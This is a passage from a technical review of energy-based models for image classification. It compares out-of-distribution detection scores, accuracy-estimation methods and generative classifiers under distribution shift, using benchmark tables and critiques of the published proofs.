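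Grathwohl and colleagues tried to detect points outside the typical set by the slope of the log-density, which they expected to be large there. This raised JEM's AUROC on house numbers from 0.67 to 0.83. But the reasoning fails for the Gaussian, whose log-density has a slope of zero at the centre and about 55 in the typical set, so the centre would score as the most familiar point. With Glow, the same score had an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers but 0.29 on faces.

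Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density would not reliably identify outliers, because density depends on how the data is represented. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a file format stores the square of the brightness instead, the density of the stored value is 1 / (2 × brightness). A brightness of 0.1 now has a density of 5, and a brightness of 0.9 has a density of about 0.56. Two values that had equal density now differ by a factor of nine, although the images are the same and whether one is an outlier should not depend on the file format. With a suitable reversible transformation, almost any point can be given a high or low density.

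Detectors trained with example outliers learn the ratio of the familiar data's density to the outliers' density. This ratio does not depend on how the data are represented, because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor. Ranking inputs by density alone is the special case of ranking by this ratio where the outliers are uniform noise, but which noise counts as uniform depends on the representation.

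These arguments apply to any density model. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Sven Elflein and colleagues (2021) tested whether energy-based models do better in practice, using several training methods on images and tabular data. They found no consistent advantage over normalising flows, the family that includes Glow. Detection improved with every training method when they used labels or restricted the network's architecture. They suspect that energy-based models trained without labels don't learn features related to an image's content.

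The results for SADA-JEM also suggest that generating realistic data and detecting outliers are separate abilities. Increasing the sampling steps from 5 to 20 raised the model's AUROC on house numbers from 0.91 to 0.98 but made its generated images worse, with FID rising from 9.4 to 13.1. This is only indirect evidence, because FID measures the samples rather than the density. But the classifier with no density training also had an AUROC of 0.91, the same as the 5-step version, which generated better images.

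## Does high energy signal a new class, a changed appearance or a likely error?

Suppose a classifier that knows only cars and trucks gives a photograph an unusually high energy. The photograph may show a bicycle. It may show a car at night, which the classifier would still label correctly, or a car that it is about to label "truck". Whether a detector should reject the photograph depends on the detector's purpose:

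| Photograph | New-class detection | Detection of any shift | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in daylight, labelled "car" | accept | accept | accept |
| Car at night, labelled "car" | accept | reject | accept |
| Car at night, labelled "truck" | accept | reject | reject |
| Bicycle in daylight | reject | reject | reject |

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates new-class detection from failure detection. It traces the practice of treating covariate-shifted images as outliers to Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method whose evaluation counted every such image as an outlier.

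One score could serve both new-class detection and failure detection if it ranked correctly classified images of known classes lowest, misclassified images of known classes next, and images of new classes highest. A developer would then only need a different threshold for each purpose. *ImageNet-OOD* gives a reason to doubt that energies follow this order, because all the detectors it tested reacted to covariate shift.

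### Counting redrawn and damaged images as familiar

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the order directly, using benchmarks that count both ordinary test images and shifted images of the same classes as familiar. The detector must separate both from images of new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adopted the same definition because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog.

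The first of three benchmarks trains a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST. Its shifted familiar images are digits from another handwriting collection and house numbers, and its near outliers are letters and items of clothing in the same white-on-black style as MNIST. The second uses CIFAR-10, and its shifted images are damaged pictures and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The third simulates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The system trains on X-rays from one source and must accept those from two others while rejecting bone X-rays and CT scans. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for near outliers.

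| Score | Digits | Objects | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 36.12 | 71.55 | 21.70 |
| Energy | 31.56 | 65.91 | 45.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.76 | 72.50 | 79.96 |
| SEM | 88.47 | 75.73 | 97.24 |

Energy did worse than guessing on digits and X-rays. In about two thirds of the digit benchmark's pairs, the outlier (a letter or item of clothing) had lower energy than the digit. When the benchmark left out the shifted digits, energy's AUROC on the same outliers was above 95. The network was also the same, so the shifted digits account for the whole drop.

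A further experiment shows that a detector can pass the usual digit test, which has no shifted digits, by checking image style alone. The researchers built a score from only the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer features. These statistics describe an image's style and contain little information about its content. The score had an AUROC of 99.78 on near outliers and 99.96 on far ones, which beat every other method.

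SEM, the method proposed in the same paper, is meant to remove style from the score. It estimates the density of the last-layer features, which reflect both content and style, and divides it by the density of the first-layer style statistics. If content and style are independent, only the density of the content remains. The division helped less than it appears to in the table. On digits, it raised the AUROC of the last-layer density from 87.28 to 88.47 on near outliers and from 60.80 to 69.73 on far outliers.

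The digit benchmark may understate the usefulness of energy. House numbers make up more than half of its familiar images, and a small network trained on handwritten digits probably mislabels many of them. Rejecting these mislabeled images would be wrong if the goal is to detect new classes, but right if the goal is to detect classifier errors. A fair evaluation must therefore also check whether energy rises when the classifier is wrong.

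### Energy as an estimate of accuracy

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) introduced the task of estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabeled set of images. Peng, Zou and colleagues used energy to make this estimate in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024). They noticed that as fog on CIFAR-10 images thickens, accuracy falls and average energy rises. Images the classifier gets right also tend to have lower energies than those it gets wrong.

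Average energy is therefore one possible estimator. Peng and colleagues prefer another, which they call meta-distribution energy (MDE). For a set of N images,

MDE = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(E(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(E(x_j)) ]

The formula applies a softmax across the images in the set instead of across the classes. Expanding the logarithm gives a simpler form:

MDE = log Σ_j exp(E(x_j)) − (average energy)

Adding the same constant to every energy raises both terms equally, so MDE measures how widely the energies are spread and ignores their overall level. A detector with a fixed threshold relies on that level. Four images that all have an energy of −10 give an MDE of log 4, or 1.39, and so do four images at −5. Two images at −12 and two at −8 give 2.71. MDE also grows with log N, so sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

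Peng and colleagues use MDE to predict accuracy by first computing it on many damaged copies of a labelled test set. For CIFAR-10, they use 19 kinds of damage at five severities, which gives 95 sets with known accuracy. They fit a straight line relating MDE to accuracy on these sets, then use it to predict accuracy on a new, unlabelled set. The next table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy across the damaged sets that the line explains. MNLI is a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

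| Task | Average confidence | Average energy | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.766 | 0.964 | 0.977 |
| ImageNet | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| MNLI | 0.499 | 0.595 | 0.680 |

On images, energy tracks accuracy very closely, and it makes little difference whether one uses the level of the energy or its spread. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plain softmax confidence tracks accuracy almost as well.

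The fitted lines also worked on new image collections with no artificial damage. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 1.78 percentage points with MDE, 2.88 with average energy and 8.61 with average confidence. Average confidence may have used less information, since it normally estimates accuracy directly, without a line fitted to labelled sets. Errors were larger on harder shifts. MDE was off by 7.68 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 8.42 on photographs chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers.

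Peng and colleagues also offer a theorem that links MDE to the classification loss, but it doesn't explain these results, so the support for MDE comes from the experiments. The theorem's last step replaces the sum over all images with the term for a single image. The MDE of a single image is always zero, because a softmax over one item is 1. That leaves only the ordinary loss for that image, which requires the label. The theorem would also suggest that MDE rises with the loss, but Peng and colleagues report that classes with higher accuracy have higher MDE.

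All the test sets in these experiments contain only known classes. If a tenth of the images showed new classes, the energies would change for a reason unrelated to the damage, and the accuracy estimated from the fitted line would be wrong. Peng and colleagues report that MDE also becomes unreliable when some classes are much rarer than others and under adversarial attack, and that it needs many images and many types of damage. The correlations also describe whole sets, and a score can track average accuracy across sets but still be poor at picking out individual mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting individual mistakes on familiar images.

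More recent estimators use a second model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a classifier's outputs become biased under shift, which biases any estimate based only on them. Their method, FRAP, combines the classifier's predictions with those of the image-and-text model CLIP and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. Its average error over 18 test sets was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best older method, which uses only the classifier's confidences, so the second model added little on average. The comparison included no energy-based estimator and used different test sets from Peng and colleagues', so it doesn't show whether MDE is still competitive.

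### SCONE: an energy margin on mixed data

Energy rises with new classes, changes of appearance and errors. Training might make it respond mainly to new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* attempts this with SCONE, a method that builds on WOODS.

WOODS pushes the energies of as many unlabelled wild images as possible above 0, while keeping those of most images known to be familiar below 0. If the wild data contains cars at night, this objective favours pushing their energies above 0 too.

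SCONE changes only the threshold that the energies of familiar images must fall below, from 0 to a negative margin η. The idea is that a network can reach very low energies on these images only by raising their logits a lot, which should also raise the logits of shifted images with similar features. The shifted images should then have energies below 0 too, with a high logit for the correct class.

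A proposition makes this precise for two classes. Let f be the difference between the two logits. Suppose every shifted image lies within a distance δ of a familiar image of the same class in feature space, and that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every familiar image is classified correctly and has an energy below η, the detector accepts every shifted image and the classifier labels it correctly, provided that

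η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

With L = 2 and δ = 3, the margin must be below −3.69. At η = −4, the logits of every familiar image differ by at least 6.61. The shift can reduce this difference by at most 6, so the correct class still has the larger logit.

The proof assumes that the two logits are always f/2 and −f/2. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this constraint, so it could meet any margin by adding a constant to every familiar image's logits, which wouldn't make any label more secure. The proof also requires L to stay small, but a network that doubles its logits to meet the margin also doubles L. The proposition therefore shows how a margin could help, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

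In the main experiment, the wild data was 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% images of house numbers. (One table caption swaps the last two shares, but its results match those given elsewhere for these proportions.) The methods in the last five rows of the table below trained on this mixture.

| Method | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, ordinary images | FPR95, house numbers |
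|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with energy score | 75.05 | 94.84 | 35.59 |
| Outlier exposure | 37.61 | 94.68 | 0.84 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 20.74 | 90.22 | 0.86 |
| WOODS (η = 0) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |
| SCONE, η = −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 |

The energy-bounded loss treated all the wild images as outliers. It detected house numbers almost perfectly, but accuracy on noisy images fell from 75.05% to 20.74%, where random guessing would score about 10%. This is direct evidence that training for detection can damage generalisation. The network could have assigned these images higher energies without changing any predicted labels, but training evidently did not produce that solution.

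SCONE avoided the damage and did almost ten points better than the ordinary classifier. The share of wild images each detector flagged helps explain the difference. Without a margin, the detector flagged 58% of them, close to the 60% that were noisy images or house numbers. With a margin of −10, it flagged 17%, so it must have accepted most of the noisy images. High energy now signalled mostly new classes, whereas without the margin it had signalled any change.

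Detection worsened as a result, as the share of house numbers that the detector accepted rose from 2.11% to 10.86%. A wider margin raised that share further without improving accuracy. The trade was not worthwhile under mild blur, where WOODS already labelled 94.76% of images correctly and SCONE gained only 0.10 points while FPR95 rose from 0.88% to 11.19%. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%.

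The gain in accuracy also depended on training with shifted images. When the wild data contained no noisy images, SCONE's accuracy on them was 76.52% and WOODS's was 76.44%, so the margin alone barely improved accuracy. When noisy images made up 10%, 50% and 90% of the wild data, SCONE's accuracy rose to 78.27%, 84.69% and 86.18%. It isn't obvious why unlabelled noisy images help, since SCONE's training still pushes their energies up. They may help by updating the averages that batch normalisation uses, which would adapt the network to noise regardless of the energy. This is not domain generalisation, since SCONE trained on images from the new domain.

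Across the four domains of PACS, SCONE's average accuracy was only slightly higher than that of ordinary training, at 86.4% compared with 85.7%. It gained almost six points on cartoons but lost about two points each on photographs and sketches. If the wild data included the test domain, as in the main experiment, SCONE was also trained on data that the ordinary classifier lacked.

### ΔEnergy: removing the best match

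*△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach for vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP converts an image and a caption such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers, then measures their cosine similarity. It classifies an image by comparing it with one caption per class. Dividing the similarity s_k for class k by a temperature τ gives that class's logit, so the energy is −log Σ_k exp(s_k/τ).

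ΔEnergy measures how much this energy rises when the highest similarity is replaced with zero. The rise should be large if an image clearly matches one caption and small if it matches several weakly, so familiar images should have a high ΔEnergy. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replace each of the two highest similarities separately and average the two rises, with τ = 0.01.

Suppose an image's similarities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, so its logits are 30, 25 and 20. Its energy is −30.0. Setting the top logit to zero raises the energy by 5.0, to −25.0. If all three similarities were 0.05 higher, the energy would start at −35.0 but still rise by 5.0.

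This is no accident. With a single caption removed, and as long as the other logits are well above zero, the score is almost exactly

ΔEnergy ≈ −log(1 − p_max)

where p_max is the softmax confidence. This always increases with confidence, so it ranks images in the same order. The version with two captions adds the same expression for the second-best class, so it differs from confidence only through that class's probability. Despite its name, ΔEnergy discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score was designed to keep.

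The experimental results match the algebra. Zhu and colleagues treated 40% of the ImageNet classes as known and the other 60% as new. The shifted images all showed known classes and were sketches, artistic renditions, deliberately difficult photographs and images from a newly collected test set.

| Score | Ordinary vs new, AUROC | Ordinary vs new, FPR95 | Shifted vs new, AUROC | Shifted vs new, FPR95 |
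|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.94 | 76.72 | 67.21 | 83.94 |
| Largest logit | 80.28 | 69.12 | 70.52 | 79.80 |
| Softmax confidence | 85.64 | 51.72 | 78.64 | 69.20 |
| ΔEnergy | 87.10 | 46.40 | 78.68 | 67.16 |

ΔEnergy's AUROC for separating shifted images of known classes from images of new classes was 0.04 points higher than softmax confidence's, and plain energy's was more than 11 points lower than either. The level of CLIP's logits seems to make detection worse on this task. Zhu and colleagues also prove that ΔEnergy accepts no more outliers than a softmax-based score for CLIP, but the proof requires the highest similarity to be at most τ × ln 2, which is 0.007 with their τ. A matching image and caption typically have a similarity of 0.2 to 0.3, far above this limit.

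#### The training bound and the Hessian

A score computed after training can't change any labels. To improve accuracy as well, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on 16 images per class. They leave both encoders unchanged and train only a short learned prefix for the captions. For each image, they keep the 40 to 60% of its features that contribute most to the best match, set the rest to zero and compute the energy E_2 of this masked image. If E_0 is the original energy, the training loss is

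cross-entropy + λ × exp(average of E_2 − E_0)

where λ is a constant. The second term rewards a lower energy for the masked image than for the complete one.

Their justification is that, under a stated condition, ΔEnergy is supposed to be at least E_0 − E_2, so training would raise its guaranteed minimum. This lower bound can't be right as printed. Suppose an image's two best captions tie with logits of 30, and masking raises one of them to 50. The condition is met, so the bound would make ΔEnergy at least 19, but removing one of two tied captions changes the energy by only log 2, or 0.69. The condition actually implies that ΔEnergy is at least E_2 − E_0, which training pushes down.

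A second theorem concerns generalisation. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the learned prefix, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the prefix changes. Earlier studies found that models tend to generalise better when the Hessians of different domains match. Zhu and colleagues prove that, after their training, the Hessians for the original and masked images differ by at most an amount proportional to ε. But they assume that masking moves the image features by at most ε and that the curvature of the new loss term is also of order ε, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The second domain also consists of masked training images, not sketches or paintings. To extend the result to a real new domain, they assume that its features lie close to those of the training domain and that a single prefix is a local minimum of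 the loss on every domain.

The accuracy gains over CoOp, an existing method that also learns a prefix but without the energy term, are modest. On the ImageNet test, the energy term raised accuracy on shifted images from 61.36% to 63.28% but lowered it on ordinary images from 82.11% to 81.52%. Accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.2% on PACS and from 78.3% to 81.7% on VLCS, another test with four domains. CLIP without any fine-tuning already reached 96.1% on PACS and 75.1% on VLCS.

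Detection also improved. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 81.90 for shifted images against new classes, 5.5 points above the best rival. The abstract's "10%-25%" must refer to weaker rivals. The rivals used other scores, which could explain part of the difference. On PACS and VLCS, Zhu and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model and changed only the score. Average FPR95 was 22.2 with a softmax-based score and 21.0 with ΔEnergy, compared with 27.2 for unmodified CLIP with the softmax-based score, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. One training procedure helped with both jobs, and the network did not have to see the new domain. But the score that separated the classes was close to softmax confidence, so this is not evidence that the energy level can do both.

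### When fog falls on everything

Full-spectrum tests shift the familiar images and mostly leave the new classes as they are. In many real systems, a change of conditions affects both. Fog on a road, for example, obscures known cars and unknown animals alike. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this case by applying each of 15 kinds of severe damage to both familiar images and outliers.

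The table shows their averages over five outlier sets for a network trained on ImageNet. ODIN is an older method that combines softmax confidence at a high temperature with a small change to the input.

| Score | Clean, AUROC | Damaged, AUROC | Clean, FPR95 | Damaged, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.94 | 72.81 | 44.64 | 71.57 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 | 38.25 | 68.91 |
| ODIN | 81.86 | 80.01 | 60.84 | 59.31 |
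| Mahalanobis distance | 80.57 | 26.25 | 79.19 | 97.83 |
| DART | 96.13 | 89.05 | 15.95 | 19.16 |

Energy's AUROC fell by about nine points but stayed well above chance. Mahalanobis distance, which did much better than energy in the full-spectrum tests, fell to an AUROC of 26.25. After damage, the outliers usually lay closer to the averages of the clean training images than the familiar images did.

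The energy results are consistent with energy mixing a signal about class with a signal about appearance. Detection is nearly perfect when only the outliers look different, as in the classic digit test, because the two signals agree. It can be worse than guessing when only the familiar images look different, because the signals conflict. When both sets have the same damage, appearance helps little in separating them, and the class signal that remains is moderate. This comparison is only rough because the tests used different networks and images.

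Lee and colleagues' own method, DART, gives up on a fixed score. It keeps two running averages of the network's features, called prototypes, one for familiar images and one for outliers. For an image at distance d_in from the familiar prototype and d_out from the outlier prototype, the score is

1 − d_in / (d_in + d_out)

The detector splits the first batch of images into two groups by softmax confidence and averages the features of each group to form two prototypes. An image at distances of 3 and 6 from these prototypes scores 0.67, which suggests that it is familiar. With every new batch, the detector scores the images, splits them again and moves the prototypes slightly towards the new averages. It does this at several layers, because noise and blur affect different layers, and averages the scores. It also checks regularly whether the two prototypes have swapped places.

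The success of this method suggests that the features of damaged images still separate known from new classes, but in a direction that depends on the damage. A function fixed in training, such as the energy, can't adapt when that direction changes. DART can, but its score for an image depends on which other images have recently arrived.

DART also relies on favourable streams. In the main tests, half of every batch consisted of outliers, all from a single set. With a different network and clean images, its AUROC was 91.15 when the outliers came from two sets of scenes, but 68.08 when all five outlier sets were mixed. On damaged images from ImageNet-O, the hardest of the five sets, its AUROC was only slightly higher than energy's, at 66.63 against 63.65. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, a method that uses stored training features had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.56 against 77.69, although DART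 accepted slightly fewer outliers at the 95% threshold.

DART leaves the classifier's weights and labels unchanged, so a car that the network mislabels in fog stays mislabelled however well the detector works.

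## Do classifiers trained as energy-based models make fewer errors on shifted data?

Correcting misclassifications of shifted images requires a better classifier, and some researchers hope to get one by training it as an energy-based model. They can test this by measuring its accuracy on shifted inputs from known classes.

*Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) has a section called "Out-of-Distribution Generalization", but its experiment measures detection of out-of-distribution images, not classification accuracy. The energy-based models had an AUROC of 0.62 at telling CIFAR-10 test images from other images, compared with 0.47 for the next best model, PixelCNN++. The energy-based models were trained without labels, so they could not classify any images.

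### What a fair comparison needs

A lower error rate on shifted images can be attributed to energy-based training only if the energy-based and ordinary classifiers have the same architecture, training data, augmentation and tuning effort. Earlier comparisons often did not meet this condition. JEM dropped batch normalisation and SADA-JEM added sharpness-aware minimisation, and each of these changes also alters an ordinary classifier's accuracy. Tuning should also rely on ordinary validation images, because a researcher who picks settings by their results on sketches, for example, has used data from the new domain.

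Accuracy on ordinary images matters too, because classifiers that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones. Suppose standard classifiers with 90% and 94% accuracy on ordinary images get 70% and 76% on shifted ones. A new model that gets 94% and 76% matches this trend, while one that gets 92% and 78% is 5 points above the 73% that the trend predicts. Researchers call this excess "effective robustness". Either model might be worth using, but only the second has a particular advantage under shift.

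When a method also adjusts something at test time, a gain could come from either the training or the adjustment. For example, Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, train an energy-based classifier and then alter each test image to lower its energy.

### Eleven JEMs from discriminative to generative

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, come closest to a fair comparison. They varied the balance between the classification and density terms of the JEM objective:

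objective = (1 − α) × log p(y | x) + α × c × log p(x)

At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it is a pure density model. The factor c is the length of the classification gradient divided by the length of the density gradient. If the density gradient is 50 times as long, c is 1/50, so at α = 0.5 both terms contribute gradients of equal length. Without this scaling, α did not control the balance smoothly and training became unstable.

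They trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data, each with a different α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the shift test, they trained the networks on ImageNet. Langevin training on full-size images would have taken too much computation, so they used a frozen, pretrained autoencoder to compress each image before passing it to the networks.

The test was an existing benchmark, model-vs-human, which has 17 sets of altered pictures in 16 broad classes such as bear, bicycle and knife. The alterations include noise, low contrast, rotation and blur, and some sets consist of sketches, silhouettes or outlines. The benchmark also includes 85,120 answers from 90 people who labelled the same pictures.

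#### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Chang Ortega and colleagues were studying whether networks see as people do, so their main measure is error consistency. It compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model and a person each label 80% of the pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A model that never made a mistake would agree with the person on 80% of pictures, the rate expected by chance, so its κ would be 0.

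Error consistency was highest at intermediate mixes, with α around 0.5 to 0.6. Even the best JEM scored lower than large generative models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more varied data.

The paper plots accuracy on the altered pictures without giving the values, and its discussion of this benchmark is about agreement with people. That agreement can rise either because a model less accurate than people improves or because a model more accurate than people gets worse, so a peak in agreement is not necessarily a peak in accuracy. So although this study isolates the effect of the training objective better than any other here, its main result does not settle whether density training reduces errors.

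The drop in agreement at α = 1 is also weak evidence about density training. The loss uses no labels at that setting, so nothing ties a given logit to a given class, and the network can't classify even ordinary images. The useful comparison is between the ordinary classifier at α = 0 and the mixtures.

#### Shape, texture and the best mix

A second test used 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Ordinary image classifiers tend to go by the texture, while people go by the shape about 96% of the time. The share of shape choices rose with α and came close to 70% in the best mixtures, well above the shares for the standard networks AlexNet and ResNet-50.

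Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the different training objectives. A classifier can often identify the class from a patch of texture, so it can lower its loss without learning the overall shape. A density model has to assign high probability to complete, coherent images, in which shape matters a great deal.

This could plausibly help with sketches and cartoons, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture. But shape bias doesn't measure accuracy either, because it leaves out every picture that the model put in neither of the two classes. A model that labelled 90 of the pictures by shape, 10 by texture and 1,100 as something else would have a shape bias of 0.9.

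The best value of α also depended on the test. It was 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, and 0.8 for matching how people's answers spread over the CIFAR-10 classes when an image is ambiguous. To make a classifier more accurate on shifted data, someone would have to choose α without seeing that data, and no single value was best across these tests.

Another of the tests shows why it matters to compare models with the same architecture. In 2021, Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of how glossy a surface looks better than a supervised ResNet did, and they took this as support for generative learning. But when Chang Ortega and colleagues used one architecture throughout, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and a mixture did better than both. The original difference probably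 came at least partly from the architectures.

#### Limits of the study

All the ImageNet models use the same autoencoder, so it can't explain the differences between them. But a separately trained encoder compresses each shifted image before it reaches the classifier, and the results might differ for networks that work on pixels. Chang Ortega and colleagues checked that an ordinary classifier trained on pixels was about as accurate as one trained on the compressed images, but they could not repeat the whole experiment with pixels.

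The curves for altered pictures come from two training runs per mix. The paper gives ranges rather than single values for some settings, such as the learning rate and the Langevin noise, so these settings may have differed between mixes.

A more direct test would take little compute. Chang Ortega and colleagues also trained three CIFAR-10 networks at each mix, 33 in all, for the test of ambiguous images. Running these networks on the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C would show how accuracy under shift changes with α, without an autoencoder.

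### Could blurring explain the effect?

Before the JEM study, the best evidence that generative training makes vision more human-like came from Imagen, a text-to-image model that can also classify images. It had an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein et al., 2026) points out that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it. Shrinking removes fine detail (high spatial frequencies), which includes much of an image's texture.

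They tested this explanation on a version of CLIP, which is not a generative model. Without changing its weights, they either blurred the test pictures or shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again. The table gives the average accuracy over the 17 sets of altered pictures.

| Model | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
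| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring made CLIP more human-like than Imagen, as measured by error consistency, without any generative training. But it also lowered CLIP's accuracy on shifted pictures by six points.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it gives the model roughly what the people saw. The people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is poor at fine detail at such short exposures. The blur that gave the best agreement was close to the one that best matches measurements of human sensitivity.

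They also calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and agreement with people on this benchmark. Error consistency can reach at most 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and this maximum falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A classifier built to make as few errors as possible would therefore have to give up agreement with people.

All 11 JEMs received the same input, so shrinking can't explain the differences between them. But density training could have a similar effect by teaching the network to rely less on fine detail. Chang Ortega and colleagues observed something like this when they ran Langevin steps on the shape-and-texture pictures. In models with a high α, the steps weakened fine texture and kept the overall shape. If density training mainly acts as a learned blur, a developer could get much of the effect by blurring the input. Wolff and colleagues raised an ordinary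 ResNet-101's shape bias to 0.8 this way, above the best JEM mixtures.

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* reports that many networks trained to be robust rely more on coarse detail, and that blurring the input can make a network more accurate on images with common kinds of damage. Noise is a likely example, since blurring averages much of it away. Whether blurring helps therefore depends on the shift and on how robust the classifier already is. A fair test of energy training would compare an energy-trained classifier with an ordinary one that receives blurred images.

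### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

The strongest accuracy results for generative training come from models that learn p(x | y), the density of inputs within each class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested such models on five standard benchmarks for distribution shift in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether a person is blond. Very few of the men are, so a classifier can do well by treating "man" as evidence for "not blond". Once it confidently labels most training images correctly this way, the loss on those images is close to zero, and training on them teaches it little about hair. The loss on the few blond men is still high, but a large network can reduce it by memorising their photographs.

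Li and colleagues argue that a model of p(x | y) has to account for the whole image, including the hair, so it keeps learning from images that the shortcut is enough to classify. To classify an image, the model applies Bayes' rule and picks the class with the largest p(x | y) × p(y).

The image classifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Each classifier adds noise to the test image, uses the model to predict that noise under each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest average error. The text classifier uses a small language model that reads a class marker before the text, and it picks the marker under which the text is most probable.

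Both models choose the class with the lowest −log p(x | y) − log p(y), which can be called an energy, but neither is trained by contrasting real inputs with negative examples, as a JEM is. The diffusion model learns from its denoising errors, and the language model's probabilities add up to 1 by construction. The results are therefore evidence about whether modelling the inputs helps under shift, but they don't show that contrastive energy training would have the same effect.

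#### Results on five benchmarks

In CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shortcut fails for some groups, and shifted accuracy is measured on the worst of these groups. Waterbirds contains bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic, many of which mention a demographic group. In Camelyon, the classifier looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. In FMoW, it classifies satellite images from later years than the training data, and shifted accuracy is measured on the worst region.

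Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary data, then on shifted data. The middle column shows the discriminative method that did best on the shifted data, from a set that included methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Standard classifier | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
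| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the best shifted accuracy on all five datasets, but the size of its advantage varied widely. On CelebA, a discriminative classifier trained by sampling both classes equally came within half a point of its shifted accuracy and was more accurate on ordinary images. On CivilComments, the same sampling change closed more than half of the gap in shifted accuracy between the standard discriminative classifier and the generative one. It lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.5 points, while the generative classifier's ordinary accuracy was almost 11 points below the standard classifier's.

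On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, so their advantage under shift was about what their higher accuracy on unshifted data predicts. Li and colleagues found effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under shift than accuracy on unshifted data predicts, on CelebA, CivilComments and two benchmarks that test unfamiliar subtypes of animals and objects. Camelyon possibly showed it too, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

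The image comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective. The generative classifier was a diffusion network with 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative one was a ResNet-50 with 26 million. Size alone probably doesn't explain the generative classifier's lead, because larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. But the architectures also differ, and the diffusion model received its images through a pretrained encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple one fitted to each dataset, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which cut the lead over the ResNets from about 46 points to 29. On Camelyon, the simple encoder raised accuracy on shifted data from 90.8% to 93.8%.

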